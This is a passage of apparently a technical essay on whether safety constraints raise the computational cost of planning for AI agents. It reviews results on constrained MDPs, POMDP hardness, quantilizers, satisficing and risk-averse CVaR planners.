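For many anytime limits, tracking the running total finds the exact optimum with much less computation. This doesn't work for a deterministic agent with a limit on average cost, which is where McMahan's scheme adds the most.

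### Approximation for memoryless policies and for variance

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) also records the lowest cost for each rounded level of reward, but for policies that use only the current state and the time. This restriction can create a conflict when two earlier states lead to the same state but need different rewards from it, because the policy can specify only one action there. McMahan's agent remembers its current demand, so it can act differently depending on where it came from.

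Khonji avoids the conflict by assuming local transitions, under which each state shares possible futures with at most a fixed number of other states at any time step. Even then, the problem is NP-hard with a horizon of only two steps, but it has an FPTAS. The assumption suits processes whose branches rarely rejoin, but not a warehouse robot that can get from almost any place to almost any other within a long shift. For the robot, the number of states with shared futures would grow with the size of the building, and the running time would grow exponentially with that number.

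The scheme also covers a limit on the probability of ever failing, as for a planetary rover that must avoid driving off a cliff. If f(s) is the probability of failing in state s itself, the total risk from s onward is

R(s) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′)

Khonji calls this a chance constraint, but it is easier to handle than a limit on the probability that a total exceeds a budget, because the planner can calculate the risk from a state without knowing what the agent did earlier.

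For agents that must limit variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a weaker kind of approximation. Variance includes the square of the mean total reward, which linear programming can't handle directly, so their algorithm divides the possible means into narrow bands. This square hardly changes within a band, so the algorithm treats it as fixed and uses a linear program to minimize the mean of the squared total. It then compares the results across all bands with a high enough mean.

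If v*(λ) is the lowest variance at which the agent can earn a mean of at least λ, the algorithm returns an estimate between

v*(λ − ν) − ε and v*(λ + ν) + ε

for any error tolerances ν and ε. The estimate may therefore be right for a slightly different mean from the one the designer asked for. Where a small increase in the required mean forces a large increase in variance, it can be far from v*(λ) itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis say that they do not know how to rule this out efficiently.

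Their algorithm is also only pseudo-polynomial. With 100 steps, whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, and tolerances of 1 for both mean and variance, the bands in their proof are so narrow that the planner must solve about six million linear programs. Each program covers every combination of a state and one of 2,001 running totals. A coarser tolerance reduces the number of programs proportionally.

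### Where approximation fails

McMahan's scheme doesn't work for chance constraints on a total, or for two or more constraints at once, even if it can handle each one alone. In both cases, finding any permitted policy is NP-hard, so accepting a worse plan doesn't help.

With a chance constraint, the planner has to choose the runs in which the agent may exceed its budget. The risk of going over from a given state can range from almost zero to almost certain, depending on how much of the budget the agent has already used, so the planner can't record a single risk for a state and a demand. McMahan relies here on Xu and Mannor's hardness result, which later work by Randour and colleagues supports.

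With two budgets, the planner can no longer identify a single best way to meet a demand. For the robot with two arms, a plan that causes wear of 4 on the left arm and 6 on the right is neither better nor worse than one that does the reverse. The planner would have to keep both, because later wear could put either one over budget, and the number of such plans can grow exponentially. Better bookkeeping can't solve this in general, because splitting the six jobs evenly between the arms is the partition problem. The same example works for two limits on average wear if the policy must be deterministic, because wear is not random here, so the average equals the actual amount.

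McMahan and Zhu show that planning under anytime constraints becomes tractable if the agent may exceed each budget slightly. Their planner tracks the running totals but rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. Over H steps, the recorded total is at most ε below the true one, so the policy the planner finds exceeds each budget by at most ε. Because rounding down never rules out a permitted policy, this policy also earns at least as much as the best permitted one.

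This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of budgets, as long as no single cost is enormous compared with the budget. Without that condition, the problem is NP-hard even with a permitted overrun, because negative costs such as refuelling can cancel very large positive ones. If costs are never negative, a 100-step task with a permitted overrun of 10% requires about 1,000 levels for each running total. Two budgets then multiply the number of states by about a million, and five multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

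In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, approximation made planning much faster. The test problems had one state, two actions and a single budget, with the rewards and costs of one action drawn at random between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method took about two seconds for 100 steps when it could exceed the budget by 10%, and less than a thousandth of a second when it could exceed the budget by 100%. But the budget in these longer tests was 100, and 100 steps that cost at most 1 each can never exceed it. The tests therefore show how fast the table grows, but they don't include problems where the budget forces difficult choices.

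### When a small violation is the whole harm

Even a small overrun may be what the constraint was meant to prevent. If a car's fuel budget is the capacity of its tank, a plan that needs 101% of the budget leaves the car stranded. McMahan and Zhu make the related point that average or probable safety does not help an agent that is actually harmed. A small overrun is less serious if the designer set the limit with a margin, as when a robot's wear budget is well below the level at which its motors fail.

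The objection doesn't apply to a single constraint of the kinds McMahan covers, because the scheme satisfies the constraint exactly. When there are several anytime budgets, McMahan and Zhu suggest planning with smaller ones. If the planner may exceed a budget B by up to ε, it plans for B − ε, so the agent still stays within B.

This guarantees safety but can greatly reduce the reward, because the agent is now sure to earn only as much as the best policy for the smaller budget. In the job example, a wear budget of 10 allows the robot to earn 10. Tightening the budget by 1%, to 9.9, rules out taking the second and third jobs together, so the best the robot can do is take the first job and earn 7, which is 30% less.

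The two-armed robot does even worse, because with 4.9 units for each arm instead of 5, it cannot complete all six jobs. The planner may then report that the task is impossible although a permitted plan exists. Tightened budgets therefore don't contradict the proof that finding a permitted policy is NP-hard.

Tightening the budget may sacrifice much less reward on ordinary problems. McMahan and Zhu compared the two versions of their planner on random problems with 10 to 50 steps, using budgets of 0.1 and 10 and a tolerance of 10%. One version earned at least the optimal reward but could exceed the budget slightly. The other used a tightened budget and never exceeded the original one. Their rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials for each length. However, each problem had only one budget, and its costs were random rather than chosen to add up to exactly the limit.

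Limits on average cost are easier to tighten if the policy may randomize. The two-route robot earns 7 under its limit of 0.4, and its safest policy earns 5 with an average cost 0.4 below the limit. To reduce its average cost by 0.04, a tenth of this slack, the robot can follow the safest policy a tenth of the time. Its reward then falls by 0.2, a tenth of the difference between 7 and 5. In general, tightening the limit by a fraction of the slack reduces the reward by at most the same fraction of the difference between the two policies' rewards, so there are no sudden drops like the one from 10 to 7.

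### The price of zero violation in learning

The slack also determines how much data a learning agent needs if its final policy must not exceed the limit at all. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities by acting. It repeats a task of H steps, each with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and has a limit on its average total cost. They compare two standards for the final policy. Both require it to earn within ε of the optimum, but relaxed feasibility lets its average cost exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

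The agent estimates transition probabilities from what it has seen, and treats actions it has rarely tried as more rewarding and less costly than they have so far appeared. This encourages it to explore. It then plans with a Lagrange multiplier. For relaxed feasibility, it uses a limit slightly above the real one, and for strict feasibility, one slightly below. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of attempts it needs is of order

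- S·A·H³/ε² under relaxed feasibility
- S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility

where ζ is the slack left by the policy with the lowest average cost.

The figure for relaxed feasibility matches the known lower bound for unconstrained agents. So if small violations are acceptable, a limit on average cost adds essentially nothing to the data the agent needs in the worst case.

Strict feasibility requires H²/ζ² times as many attempts as relaxed feasibility, where H is the number of steps and ζ is the slack. For a task with 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions, a slack of 1 and an error of 1, the formulas give 100,000 attempts under relaxed feasibility and 10 million under strict feasibility. The ratio depends only on the slack as a share of the number of steps. A slack of half the number of steps gives a ratio of 4, and a slack of a hundredth gives 10,000.

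The ratio comes from the size of the safety margin. To guarantee zero violation, the agent has to aim below the limit by more than the error in its cost estimates. But a wide margin would lose too much reward, so Liu and colleagues set it at ζε/2H. In the 10-step example, this is 0.05, while relaxed feasibility lets the agent aim 0.5 above the limit. The strict agent therefore has to estimate its costs about ten times as precisely, which takes about a hundred times the data because statistical errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

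No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Earlier researchers had proved a matching lower bound for agents with a generative model, a simulator that lets them try any action in any state on request. An agent that has to reach a state before trying actions there needs at least as much data. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) describes the slack as what determines the problem's difficulty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds that the data required also grows with 1/ζ² for agents that maximize their long-run average reward.

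All these figures count data, not computation. Before each attempt, Liu and colleagues' algorithm alternates many times between finding the best policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. For the 10-step example, their formulas give about 10,000 rounds under relaxed feasibility and a million under strict feasibility, again ignoring constants. An agent without the constraint has no multiplier to adjust. Learning with a relaxed limit therefore takes about as much data as learning without one, but more computing time. Whether data or computation matters more depends on the setting. A robot that learns in a warehouse uses time and equipment on every attempt, while one that learns in a fast simulator mostly uses computation.

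Zero violation is also a weaker guarantee here than it may sound, because it applies only to the average cost of the final policy. Single runs can still go over the limit. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies the agent used while learning, some of which may exceed the limit even on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover the learning period, when the agent underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried.

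For an anytime limit, the final policy can stay within the budget on every run. McMahan and Zhu's learning method needs more data than unconstrained learning, by a factor of about the number of possible running totals. If a robot measures its wear in whole units up to 100, that factor is roughly 100. But they list as an open problem how to learn such a policy without exceeding the budget during learning. For limits on average cost, some earlier methods reduce violations during learning, but they assume that the agent starts with a policy already known to be safe.

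## The reply that unconstrained planning is hard too

The argument that safety makes planning harder compares a safe agent with one that can find its best plan in polynomial time. To plan that fast, the rival agent needs a table of every state and has to know which state it is in. A program that negotiates contracts or writes software has no such table and rarely knows everything relevant to its next move. According to this reply, any agent capable enough to compete seriously already faces intractable planning problems, so a safety constraint doesn't turn an easy problem into a hard one.

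The premise that unconstrained planning is hard too is largely right, but it doesn't follow that the constraint puts an agent at no disadvantage. Some of the evidence usually offered for the premise supports the original argument instead.

### Acting without seeing the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation at each step instead of seeing the state. A robot's camera may show a closed door but not whether anyone is behind it, so two different states look the same.

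*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that even approximate planning is hard for such agents. One of its proofs concerns stationary policies, which here choose an action from the latest observation alone. Like the hardness proofs for stationary safe agents, it turns a 3-satisfiability puzzle into a planning problem. The agent works through the clauses in order. At each step it observes only a variable's name and sets that variable to true or false. Because the observation is the same wherever the variable appears, a stationary policy must give it the same value in every clause. The agent gets a large reward if its choices satisfy every clause, and a reward of 1 otherwise.

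Suppose a fast planner guarantees at least 1% of the best possible reward, and the large reward is 200. If the puzzle has a solution, the planner's policy must earn at least 2. The only possible rewards are 1 and 200, so it earns 200, and its actions give a solution. The same argument works for any other percentage, with a different large reward. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee any fixed share of the best reward. It can't even guarantee a policy as good as the average stationary policy.

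Lusena and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that also use the time step, even if the agent observes nothing. At the start of each round, the process picks one of m clauses at random, and the agent can't see which. The agent then sets all the variables in a fixed order, and it reaches the next round only if its values satisfy that clause. It earns a reward of 1 if it survives m² rounds. If some set of values satisfies every clause, a policy that repeats those values always survives. If none does, the agent survives each round with probability at most 1 − 1/m. With ten clauses, its chance of surviving all 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000. A planner guaranteed to come even roughly close to the best expected reward could therefore distinguish these two cases.

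Policies that use the whole history are even harder to compute. With ten possible observations and ten steps, such a policy may need an entry for each of about 11 billion histories, so just writing it down could take too long. Lusena and colleagues therefore consider only how much reward the best policy would earn. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate even this to within a fixed percentage unless P = PSPACE.

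McMahan's scheme finds a policy within any chosen error of the best deterministic policy when there is a single budget. No comparable scheme exists for general POMDPs, in which the agent may not observe the full state of the world. In the worst case, a reward-maximizing agent with a poor view of the world can therefore face a harder planning problem than a safe agent with a full view.

These are again worst cases. Lusena and colleagues point out that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and that some mazes require only one bit of memory. Later research has identified conditions that make planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives an approximate algorithm for POMDPs whose observations always carry some minimum amount of information about the state. A quasipolynomial running time such as n^(log n) means about 10³⁰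 steps for n = 1,000, which is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹ steps for 2ⁿ but still too many for any computer. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) obtain the same kind of running time under a different condition, decodability, also with an approximate algorithm. A computer can work out how decodable a given POMDP is in polynomial time, whereas measuring the earlier condition exactly is NP-hard in the worst case.

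### Worlds with too many states to list

Full observation doesn't help much if the table is too large. Twenty doors that can each be open or closed have about a million combinations, and forty doors have about a trillion. Yet a description of the doors, with a rule for how each action affects each one, might fit on a few pages. A planner that builds the table from this description takes time exponential in the description's length.

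Better algorithms can't avoid this in general. For fully observed worlds with compact descriptions, Lusena and colleagues prove that finding a policy within a fixed amount of the optimum is EXP-hard. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and some of them provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the NP-hardness results, doesn't depend on a conjecture. However, the proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, and any fixed amount is tiny beside them. The proof therefore rules out fast planners that can get as close to the optimum as a user wants, but not ones that guarantee, say, half the optimum.

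This is the best evidence for the reply, because almost every interesting environment has a compact description and an enormous number of states. Tracking a damage budget with a counter that runs from 0 to 100 multiplies the number of states by 101, roughly the effect of adding seven doors. If a robot's planner can already handle 200 doors, adding the counter may make little difference, provided that the planner's shortcuts work as well for counters as for doors.

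### Decisions that affect one another's value

Planning can also be hard without a long sequence of steps. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies an agent that makes many decisions at once and maximizes the expected utility of the combined result. With n decisions and k options for each, the agent has kⁿ combinations to choose from, and Camara examines when it can avoid searching through them all.

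In Camara's example, a buyer can eat only one fruit before it spoils, so she only cares whether at least one arrives. Suppose she orders apples, pears and plums, each from either a northern or a southern supplier. The weather determines which suppliers can deliver, and the four kinds of weather in the table are equally likely.

| Weather | Suppliers able to deliver |
|---|---|
| Dry | Northern apples, northern pears |
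| Wet | Southern apples, northern plums |
| Windy | Southern pears, southern plums |
| Frosty | Northern apples, southern plums |

A buyer who wanted as much fruit as possible could decide each order separately. She would choose northern apples, because they arrive in two kinds of weather and southern apples in only one, and she would choose southern plums for the same reason. Either kind of pears would do. But if she orders northern apples and southern plums, nothing arrives in wet weather, whichever pears she picks. To be sure of getting something, she needs northern apples, southern pears and northern plums, or the opposite supplier for all three, and she can find these combinations only by considering the orders together.

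Each row is in effect a clause with two conditions, such as "the apples are northern or the pears are northern". The buyer's expected utility is the share of clauses that her orders satisfy. Maximizing it is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard. (If some combination satisfies every clause, as here, a fast algorithm can find it. The hard cases are those in which every combination fails in some weather.)

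Camara proves that if a utility function treats all decisions alike, maximizing expected utility is NP-hard unless the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. With such a sum, the agent can make each decision on its own. When the decisions play different roles, the agent can handle some interactions between them. For instance, someone might decide what sunscreen and coat to buy for each place she could live, and only then choose the place. Assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, Camara shows that maximization is tractable only if such interactions are sufficiently sparse.

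The theorem supports the reply less than it first appears to. A risk-neutral agent, which maximizes its average total income, has an easy planning problem because its utility is a sum. The problem becomes NP-hard if the agent's utility is a curved function of total income, as it is under any form of risk aversion. Planning is therefore harder for the cautious agent than for the risk-neutral one, as the original argument claims.

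The hard cases include exponential utility, even though planning for it is easy in an ordinary MDP. It is hard for Camara's agent because the agent commits to all its choices before seeing the weather, which affects many of the results at once. In an ordinary MDP, the weather would be part of the state, and the agent could see it. When an unseen cause links the results, the average of a product no longer equals the product of the averages, so the agent can't evaluate its choices one by one. An agent that only wants the highest average total doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

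Camara's result therefore proves a rival's problem hard only if the rival's goal is itself more complicated than a total, as many goals are. For example, a manufacturer needs at least one working supplier for each part, and a software company gains little from nine finished modules if the tenth is missing.

### Ideal rationality and the knapsack problem

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue more broadly, in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, that meeting the statistician Leonard Savage's standard of rational choice is computationally intractable in most situations, for machines as well as people. Under that standard, a rational agent can rank every available act and behaves as if it maximized expected utility under its own beliefs.

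Defenders of Savage often answer that people don't have to do the calculation and need only behave as if they had. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that an agent whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem must somehow be solving it. This seems right, and it applies equally to an AI system that supposedly maximizes reward.

In the main example, a person chooses from ten items to pack in a bag with a weight limit of 265. The best selection weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375. A greedy packer, who takes items in order of value per unit of weight, stops at a weight of 223 and a value of 322, because the lightest item left weighs 43 and would put the bag one unit over the limit.

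Bossaerts and colleagues also report an experiment in which people solved puzzles of this kind with 10 to 12 items. They rated each puzzle by how many items someone would have to pack first for the greedy method to complete the best selection. About 77% of participants solved the puzzles that needed none, but only about 7% solved those that needed four. Difficulty therefore varied widely among puzzles that were nearly the same size and all tiny by the standards of complexity theory.

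The example is limited evidence about unconstrained agents, because the bag's weight limit is itself a constraint. Without it, the packer would take everything. Like the car with a limited fuel supply, the example shows only that a rival without safety rules can still face a hard problem if its resources are limited. Bossaerts and colleagues add that many problems are also hard to approximate, but the knapsack problem isn't one of them, since it has an FPTAS.

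### What "both are hard" leaves open

Any problem without a constraint can be rewritten as one with a constraint that never binds. If every action has a cost of zero, for instance, every policy stays within the budget. A planner that could solve all constrained problems could therefore solve all unconstrained ones too. In the worst case, the general constrained problem is never easier, and the hardness of POMDPs and compactly described worlds applies to safe agents on top of any hardness from their constraints. (A particular constraint can still simplify a particular problem, as the zero-collision budget did for the delivery robot.)

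The reply defeats one version of the original argument, in which a bigger task lengthens the rival's planning time polynomially and the safe agent's exponentially. But it doesn't show that the planning overhead is small. Suppose one agent's method takes 1.1ⁿ steps and the other's takes 1.2ⁿ. Both grow exponentially, but at n = 100 the first takes about 14,000 steps and the second about 83 million.

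Since neither agent can solve its problem exactly, both use heuristics, methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara describes an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. A sensible user stops it after a minute and accepts a worse answer on the remaining 1%. A safety constraint might raise that 1% to 2% or to 60%. The safe agent's handicap depends on the size of that increase, or equivalently on how much more computation its heuristic needs to find an equally good plan.

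Some overheads are the same whichever planner the agent uses. The search for a Lagrange multiplier calls the planner about twenty times, whether each call solves a small tabular problem exactly or runs a crude search through a vast environment. If the planner is only approximate, the final mixture of policies is also no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

A constraint can also rule out a heuristic. Lusena and colleagues mention a simple method for POMDPs, which is to find the most likely state and act as if it were certain. Suppose a robot believes there is a 90% chance that a corridor is clear, and that it will hit somebody if it enters when the corridor isn't clear. Taking the corridor earns 10 if it is clear and nothing if it isn't, while a detour earns 4. A robot that treats the corridor as clear takes it and earns 9 on average, which is the right choice if only reward matters. But if the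 operator allows at most a 5% chance of collision, the heuristic produces a forbidden plan, because it ignores the 10% chance that the corridor isn't clear.

The heuristic is easy to repair for one corridor, since the robot can require 95% confidence before entering. Over a long shift, though, the risks from many corridors add up, and the robot has to decide how to divide its allowed risk among them. A reward-maximizing robot can ignore unlikely states that have little effect on its average reward, but a safe robot often has to account for them. The safe robot's overhead may therefore be larger under partial observation than in a fully observed world, though none of the theorems establishes how much larger.

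### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Some safety measures reduce the planner's work, such as having an agent aim for an acceptable range of results instead of the best possible one. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They worry that an agent that maximizes a badly specified reward will take extreme actions its designers didn't foresee. Their agent instead has a target set of acceptable average totals for one or more quantities, such as parcels delivered and energy used. The algorithm requires a known, fully observed MDP in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

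With one measure, the planner first uses backward induction to find the highest and lowest average totals the agent can achieve from each state. The agent can achieve any average in between by mixing the policies that produce those two totals. It then passes its target forward as it acts.

Suppose a robot needs to deliver 4 more parcels on average, and its next action leads to a clear or a cluttered floor with equal probability. It can deliver between 2 and 10 parcels on the clear floor and between 0 and 4 on the cluttered one, so its overall average can be anywhere from 1 to 7. The target of 4 is halfway along that range. The robot therefore aims for the halfway point on whichever floor it reaches, which is 6 on the clear floor and 2 on the cluttered one, and these average to 4. If the target is a range, the robot moves it in the same way and shrinks it where it doesn't fit within what the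 robot can achieve on that floor.

The agent can also choose its actions fairly freely. If its target is 4 and it picks an action that leads to at least 5, it can balance this with another that leads to at most 3 and choose between them with equal probability. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to favour cautious actions, such as ones that avoid side effects.

With two measures, the achievable averages form a polygon instead of an interval, and the polygon can have a great many corners. The planner replaces it with a triangle inside it, whose corners are the results of three fixed policies. With three measures it uses a tetrahedron, and in general a simplex, which has d + 1 corners in d dimensions. To pass a target forward, the agent finds the target's position relative to the corners of the current simplex and takes the matching position in the next one. This takes much less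 work than handling the exact shapes.

Preparing the simplices takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of a state, an action and a next state. Each later step takes time that doesn't depend on the number of states, but grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues could not prove a limit on the time needed to find suitable corner policies, but in their tests on random problems, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

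This shows that a kind of safe agent can plan efficiently, but not more efficiently than a maximizer. Ordinary backward induction also takes time proportional to the number of state, action and next-state combinations. With one measure, the target-based planner needs both the maximizing and the minimizing policy, so it takes about twice as much computation as a planner that only maximizes. It avoids the extra computation of finding the best policy within a constraint by changing the task. The robot above, for example, stops at an average of 4 parcels although it could deliver 7. Its target is met only on average, so the objections to limits on average cost also apply here.

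Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, reach a similar conclusion for two-player games in which an agent must keep its discounted cost within a threshold. With standard numerical methods, meeting a threshold saves little computation compared with finding the optimum. They find a faster method, based on simple machines called automata, when the discount factor is a whole number. In their convention, a factor of 2 means that each step's cost counts half as much as the previous one's. Meeting a threshold can therefore take less computation than optimizing, but only for some problems and with the right algorithm.

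### Sampling, pruning and shorter horizons

A quantilizer draws plans from a trusted source, such as a record of what people have done, and picks at random from the best few. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for such agents as a safer alternative to maximizers. For example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash along the way if its goal doesn't mention crashes.

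To keep roughly the top 1%, a quantilizer can draw 1,000 plans from the trusted source, rank them and choose one of the best ten at random. This takes 1,000 evaluations, whether there are a million possible plans or 10¹⁰⁰. It also limits the risk of disaster, because keeping the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as it is in the source. If the source produces a disastrous plan once in a million draws, the quantilizer will choose one at most once in 10,000 runs.

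The quantilizer needs few evaluations because it samples plans, but a rival can sample too. The rival can draw the same 1,000 plans and choose the one with the highest expected reward, which takes no more evaluations and gives at least as much expected reward. If a disastrous plan has the highest expected reward of all possible plans, the rival has a chance of up to about one in 1,000 of choosing it. Compared with this rival, the quantilizer has essentially no planning overhead but forgoes some reward. Neither agent is likely to find an excellent plan that the trusted source almost never produces.

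Forbidding actions shrinks the search. If an agent has ten actions at every step and looks five steps ahead, it has 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences to consider. If a safety rule forbids four of the actions, 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences remain, which is 92% fewer. With the original amount of computation, the agent could then look six steps ahead. The reduction is smaller for backward induction on a table, which compares actions state by state and so does only 40% less work.

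Whether this changes the task depends on which actions the rule forbids. If they were never part of the best plan, the agent loses nothing, and a rival would also benefit from leaving them out of its search. If they are no better or worse than the others, the best of the 100,000 sequences avoids all four only about 8% of the time, so the safe agent will usually have to choose a worse one. The agent also has to recognize forbidden actions without much computation. A ban on entering the loading bay is easy to check, but checking a ban on any action that could eventually cause an injury may require as much planning as the ban saves.

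An unconstrained agent is free to adopt any of these restrictions as a shortcut. In principle, then, a safe agent never needs less computation than the best possible rival to reach the same reward. A restriction can make it cheaper than a rival that actually searches through more plans, and real rivals may well do so, but that advantage lasts only until they copy the shortcut. (If they copy a ban on dangerous actions, they also become safer.)

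Shortening the horizon saves even more computation under partial observation, where known exact methods take time exponential in the number of steps. With ten possible observations, cutting the horizon from ten steps to five reduces the number of histories from about 11 billion to about 111,000. But an agent that plans only five steps ahead is solving a different problem, because it ignores everything that happens later. How much reward it loses depends on how far ahead its work requires it to plan.

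A short planning horizon can also make some safety constraints hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot must never exceed a limit on motor wear, and it comes to a one-way passage whose exit ramp, six steps in, would put it over the limit. If the robot looks only five steps ahead, it won't detect the ramp until it has entered the passage and can't turn back. A rival without the limit can take the same route and accept the extra wear. A safe agent may therefore have to look further ahead than its rival to stay within its limits, and it would then lose some of the computational saving from a short horizon.

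## How large the overhead is in working agents

Safe agents and their rivals both rely on heuristics in practice, so only experiments can show how large the overhead is. The most useful experiment would measure how much extra computation a safe agent needs to find an equally good plan. Most published experiments measure something else, usually how much safer an agent becomes when its designer changes the objective, but their results still give some idea of the overhead.

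The clearest evidence comes from online planners, which choose each action by simulating possible futures for a fixed time, rather than working out a complete policy in advance. If caution made the search much harder, a cautious planner with the same few seconds would often choose badly.

### How caution changes the search

PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, both published in 2018, are standard online planners for agents that can't observe the full state. They represent the agent's beliefs by particles, which are guesses about the current state, each weighted by how well it fits the observations so far. The planners build a tree of possible actions and observations from these particles and average the simulated costs along the branches. PFT-DPW moves a whole set of particles forward at each step, while POMCPOW simulates one particle at a time.

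*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts both planners to minimize iterated CVaR. The adapted planners average over only the worst fraction of the beliefs that an action may lead to, whereas the ordinary planners average over all of them.

This change could slow the search in several ways. An ordinary planner can update an average with one small calculation after each simulation, but the cautious planner has to recalculate the CVaR over all the branches. The adapted planners also do without rollouts, a common way to estimate the value of a new branch by quickly playing it out at random. Instead, they follow every simulated path to the full planning depth. Finally, if a planner is evaluating the worst tenth of outcomes, the other nine tenths provide little information, so it may need many more simulations.

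Judging by the paper's guarantees, this last effect could be enormous. The guarantees limit how far a plan's estimated cost can fall below its true cost, given the number of branches simulated for each action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a planner that averages over the worst 10% of outcomes instead of all of them needs about 4,200 times as many branches per action to keep the same guarantee in a three-step plan, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as many in a ten-step plan.

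These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so that many simulations would be enough, but a planner may do well with far fewer. In the experiments, every planner had four seconds per action and looked up to ten steps ahead. The table gives the estimated iterated CVaR of cost at the 10% level, averaged over 200 episodes, so lower is better. In LaserTag, a robot hunts an opponent it can locate only through noisy range measurements. In LightDark, the robot crosses an area with obstacles and can locate itself accurately only near beacons.

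| Task | Planner | Ordinary version | Cautious version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaserTag | POMCPOW | 15.06 | 12.47 | 17% |
| LaserTag | PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 16.33 | 37% |
| LightDark | POMCPOW | 25.73 | 16.72 | 35% |
| LightDark | PFT-DPW | 37.68 | 18.52 | 51% |

The cautious planners did better in all four comparisons, so the benefit of optimizing the right objective outweighed any loss from the extra work. But this is a fairly easy test to pass, because the ordinary planners weren't designed to reduce iterated CVaR. A cautious planner could fall far short of the best possible plan and still beat one that optimized something else.

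The measurement is also crude. Pariente and Indelman estimated iterated CVaR by looking three steps ahead with five simulated branches at each step. At the 10% level, the CVaR of five samples is just the worst of the five. The LightDark task discounts the future so heavily that a cost five steps ahead counts for about 3% of an immediate one, which makes long plans nearly irrelevant. They report no figures for average reward or for running time at equal quality, so the experiment doesn't measure how much value the agent gives up or the planning overhead.

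### Caution about the current state

A simpler method changes only the costs that the planner adds up. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, also by Pariente and Indelman (2026), applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about its current situation. Suppose a robot believes there is a 10% chance that somebody is standing in a corridor, and a collision would cost 100. An ordinary planner gives entering the corridor an expected cost of 10, while the cautious planner, using CVaR at the 10% level, gives it a cost of 100. The cautious planner then adds up and averages future costs in the usual way.

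In theory the overhead is small. With 200 particles, the planner has to sort 200 costs instead of averaging them, which takes roughly 1,500 comparisons. Making the agent more cautious worsens the guarantee on the number of particles but not the one on the number of simulated branches. The particle guarantee worsens by a factor of about 100 when the planner goes from averaging all outcomes to averaging only the worst 10%, and that factor stays the same however far ahead the planner looks.

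This simplicity makes the method's caution narrower. An agent that can see the full state has no uncertainty of this kind, so the method would not change its behaviour in the paper's basic model. The method also doesn't directly control the chance of a very bad total over a whole episode.

Pariente and Indelman tested it on four tasks, with 500 episodes per planner and the usual four seconds per action. The tasks were versions of LightDark and LaserTag; Push, in which a robot pushes an object past an obstacle; and PacMan, in which the agent avoids two ghosts. The table shows the results for the three versions of POMCPOW. "Worst tenth" is the average total over the worst 10% of episodes, and "danger" is the number of collisions or steps in a dangerous area per episode.

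| Task | Version of POMCPOW | Mean total | Worst tenth | Danger | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | Ordinary | −104.1 | −451.9 | 2.28 | 100% |
| LightDark | Iterated CVaR | −21.1 | −76.6 | 0.31 | 100% |
| LightDark | CVaR of immediate cost | −23.3 | −86.2 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Push | Ordinary | −12.2 | −44.9 | 2.79 | 64% |
| Push | Iterated CVaR | −12.5 | −33.1 | 2.18 | 71% |
| Push | CVaR of immediate cost | −13.9 | −22.4 | 1.66 | 33% |
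| LaserTag | Ordinary | −1.0 | −83.2 | 4.03 | 100% |
| LaserTag | Iterated CVaR | −5.5 | −11.4 | 0.02 | 100% |
| LaserTag | CVaR of immediate cost | −4.3 | −11.5 | 0.04 | 100% |
| PacMan | Ordinary | −9.6 | −67.6 | 0.90 | n/a |
| PacMan | Iterated CVaR | −6.3 | −41.6 | 0.63 | n/a |
| PacMan | CVaR of immediate cost | −14.5 | −45.5 | 0.57 | n/a |

Including the results for PFT-DPW, there are 16 comparisons between a cautious planner and its ordinary version. The cautious planner did better in the worst tenth of episodes in 14 of them. Its mean total was higher in seven and lower in nine, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. (Pariente and Indelman write that CVaR of the immediate cost also gives the best worst-tenth results on every task. In their own figures, the iterated CVaR version of POMCPOW is ahead on three of the four, by a very small margin in LaserTag.)

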